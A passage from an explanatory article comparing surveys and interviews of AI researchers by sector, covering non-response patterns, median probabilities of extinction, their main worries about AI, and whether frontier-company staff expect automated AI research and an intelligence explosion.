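By this count, industry researchers as a whole were almost equally common among respondents and non-respondents. But people with no academic post, nearly all of whom presumably worked in industry, were about 62% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. That is close to the 61% that Grace and colleagues reported for industry in 2023.

At least 15% of the 2019 respondents worked in both sectors, which raised the industry share. Many may have been PhD students with company internships, since 33% of respondents were enrolled in a PhD, compared with 20% of non-respondents. If the 2023 team counted such people as academics, the two surveys found nearly the same pattern, with researchers who work only for companies underrepresented. If it counted them as industry, participation by company researchers fell considerably between 2019 and 2023.

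The same choice affects the comparison of opinions. An industry group that includes student interns will tend to resemble academia, because many of its members are academics.

### How worried researchers are

Respondents in 2019 also divided 100% probability among ESPAI's five long-run outcomes. Among 373 people from the new and recontacted samples combined, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2% and the mean was 7%. Zhang and colleagues do not split these answers by workplace. The 2% median shows that the answer can vary between large groups of AI researchers, even though ESPAI's median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

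The best test of the matching medians for extinction would be a later run of ESPAI that repeated the question and the comparison. AI Impacts does not appear to have published any results from the 2024 run, but it has reported some people's reasons for declining to take part. The invitation included a link where they could explain why, and twelve did so, out of tens of thousands. Two of the twelve gave among their reasons a wish to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. Twelve people are far too few to show how common that motive is in either sector.

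In the largest survey with a breakdown by sector, respondents gave opinions instead of probabilities. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues ran it in the summer of 2024 and describe it in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server popular with both company researchers and academics, and analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4%. The response rate they give, 7.6%, counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Of the respondents, 77% said they worked for universities or research organisations and 23% for companies or the public sector, so at most about 980 worked for companies.

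Company researchers were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. This fits the 2023 ESPAI, in which industry respondents gave slightly higher probabilities to good outcomes. But respondents could have taken "the risks of AI" to mean anything from fraud to extinction. On most other questions, the two sectors gave similar answers. For example, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers thought AI companies should need explicit permission from creators to train on their work.

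The questionnaire also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% of the answers concerned existential risk, and another 4% concerned alignment and control. O’Donovan and colleagues compared the sectors' answers and list several differences:

- 7% of company researchers named hype, compared with 4% of researchers at universities and research organisations.
- 9% of company researchers named jobs, compared with 7%.
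- Almost no company researchers named environmental damage, compared with 2%.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, and if it compared the sectors on all of them, two or three would look significant even if the sectors had identical worries. The difference on jobs is small enough to be one of these chance results.

Existential risk is not on the list, and the paper gives no figures for it by sector. A significant difference would probably have been reported, so the omission suggests there was none. The survey was large enough to detect a difference of about two percentage points, such as 3% in one sector and 5% in the other.

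The 3% figure is compatible with ESPAI's median of 5% because the two measure different things. Someone might think there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction and still worry most about misuse, which they consider almost certain. Industry and academic researchers could therefore differ in their main worry but agree on the probability of extinction, or vice versa.

The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. AI Impacts points out that O'Donovan and colleagues' survey had a much lower response rate than ESPAI, reported no attempt to measure non-response bias and excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. The low response rate is a particular problem for comparing sectors, because O'Donovan and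 colleagues paid no one to take part and do not report whether company researchers responded less often than academics.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. People can hold that view for many reasons, so we cannot infer from it what probability they would give to extinction.

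### Researchers at the leading AI companies

All these surveys treat industry as one group or mix it with other kinds of employer. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) separated researchers at the leading AI companies from everyone else and found a much sharper divide. They interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at "frontier" companies (defined as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), four who used to, and nine academics.

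The interviews covered whether AI could automate AI research, and whether this could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster than before. Most frontier-company researchers saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Most participants in both groups considered automated AI research a serious risk, but those with little concern were mostly academics.

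The study also included two researchers at other large technology companies and a startup founder. They and the two participants from non-profits mostly expected major obstacles, as many of the academics did. This suggests that the important divide may be between frontier companies and everyone else, though the evidence is weak with so few people. A survey that groups all companies together could miss that divide.

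Participants offered several explanations. Frontier-company researchers said that they had watched AI improve quickly and that their leaders encouraged discussion of these scenarios. One academic said that raising them at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some participants thought that people who already believed in rapid progress were more likely to join the companies. That would produce a gap between the groups even if working at a company changed nobody's mind. Sceptics added that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

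The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 accepted, ten of whom came through personal connections or recommendations from other participants. The others had written papers or contributed to workshops on related subjects, so the academics had probably thought about automated AI research more than most of their colleagues. That would tend to make the gap look smaller than it is, but the team also looked for people who disagreed with each other, which could make it look larger. The study did not ask for probabilities of extinction.

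These sources neither confirm nor contradict the 2023 finding that industry and academic researchers give extinction the same median probability. The 2019 survey and LEAP found no clear gap in expectations about AI progress, but people who agree about progress can still disagree about danger. O'Donovan and colleagues found company researchers somewhat less sympathetic to public worries, but did not ask how likely extinction is. The interviews give the best reason to expect a real difference, but it concerns researchers at frontier companies, and the ESPAI papers don't report their results separately.
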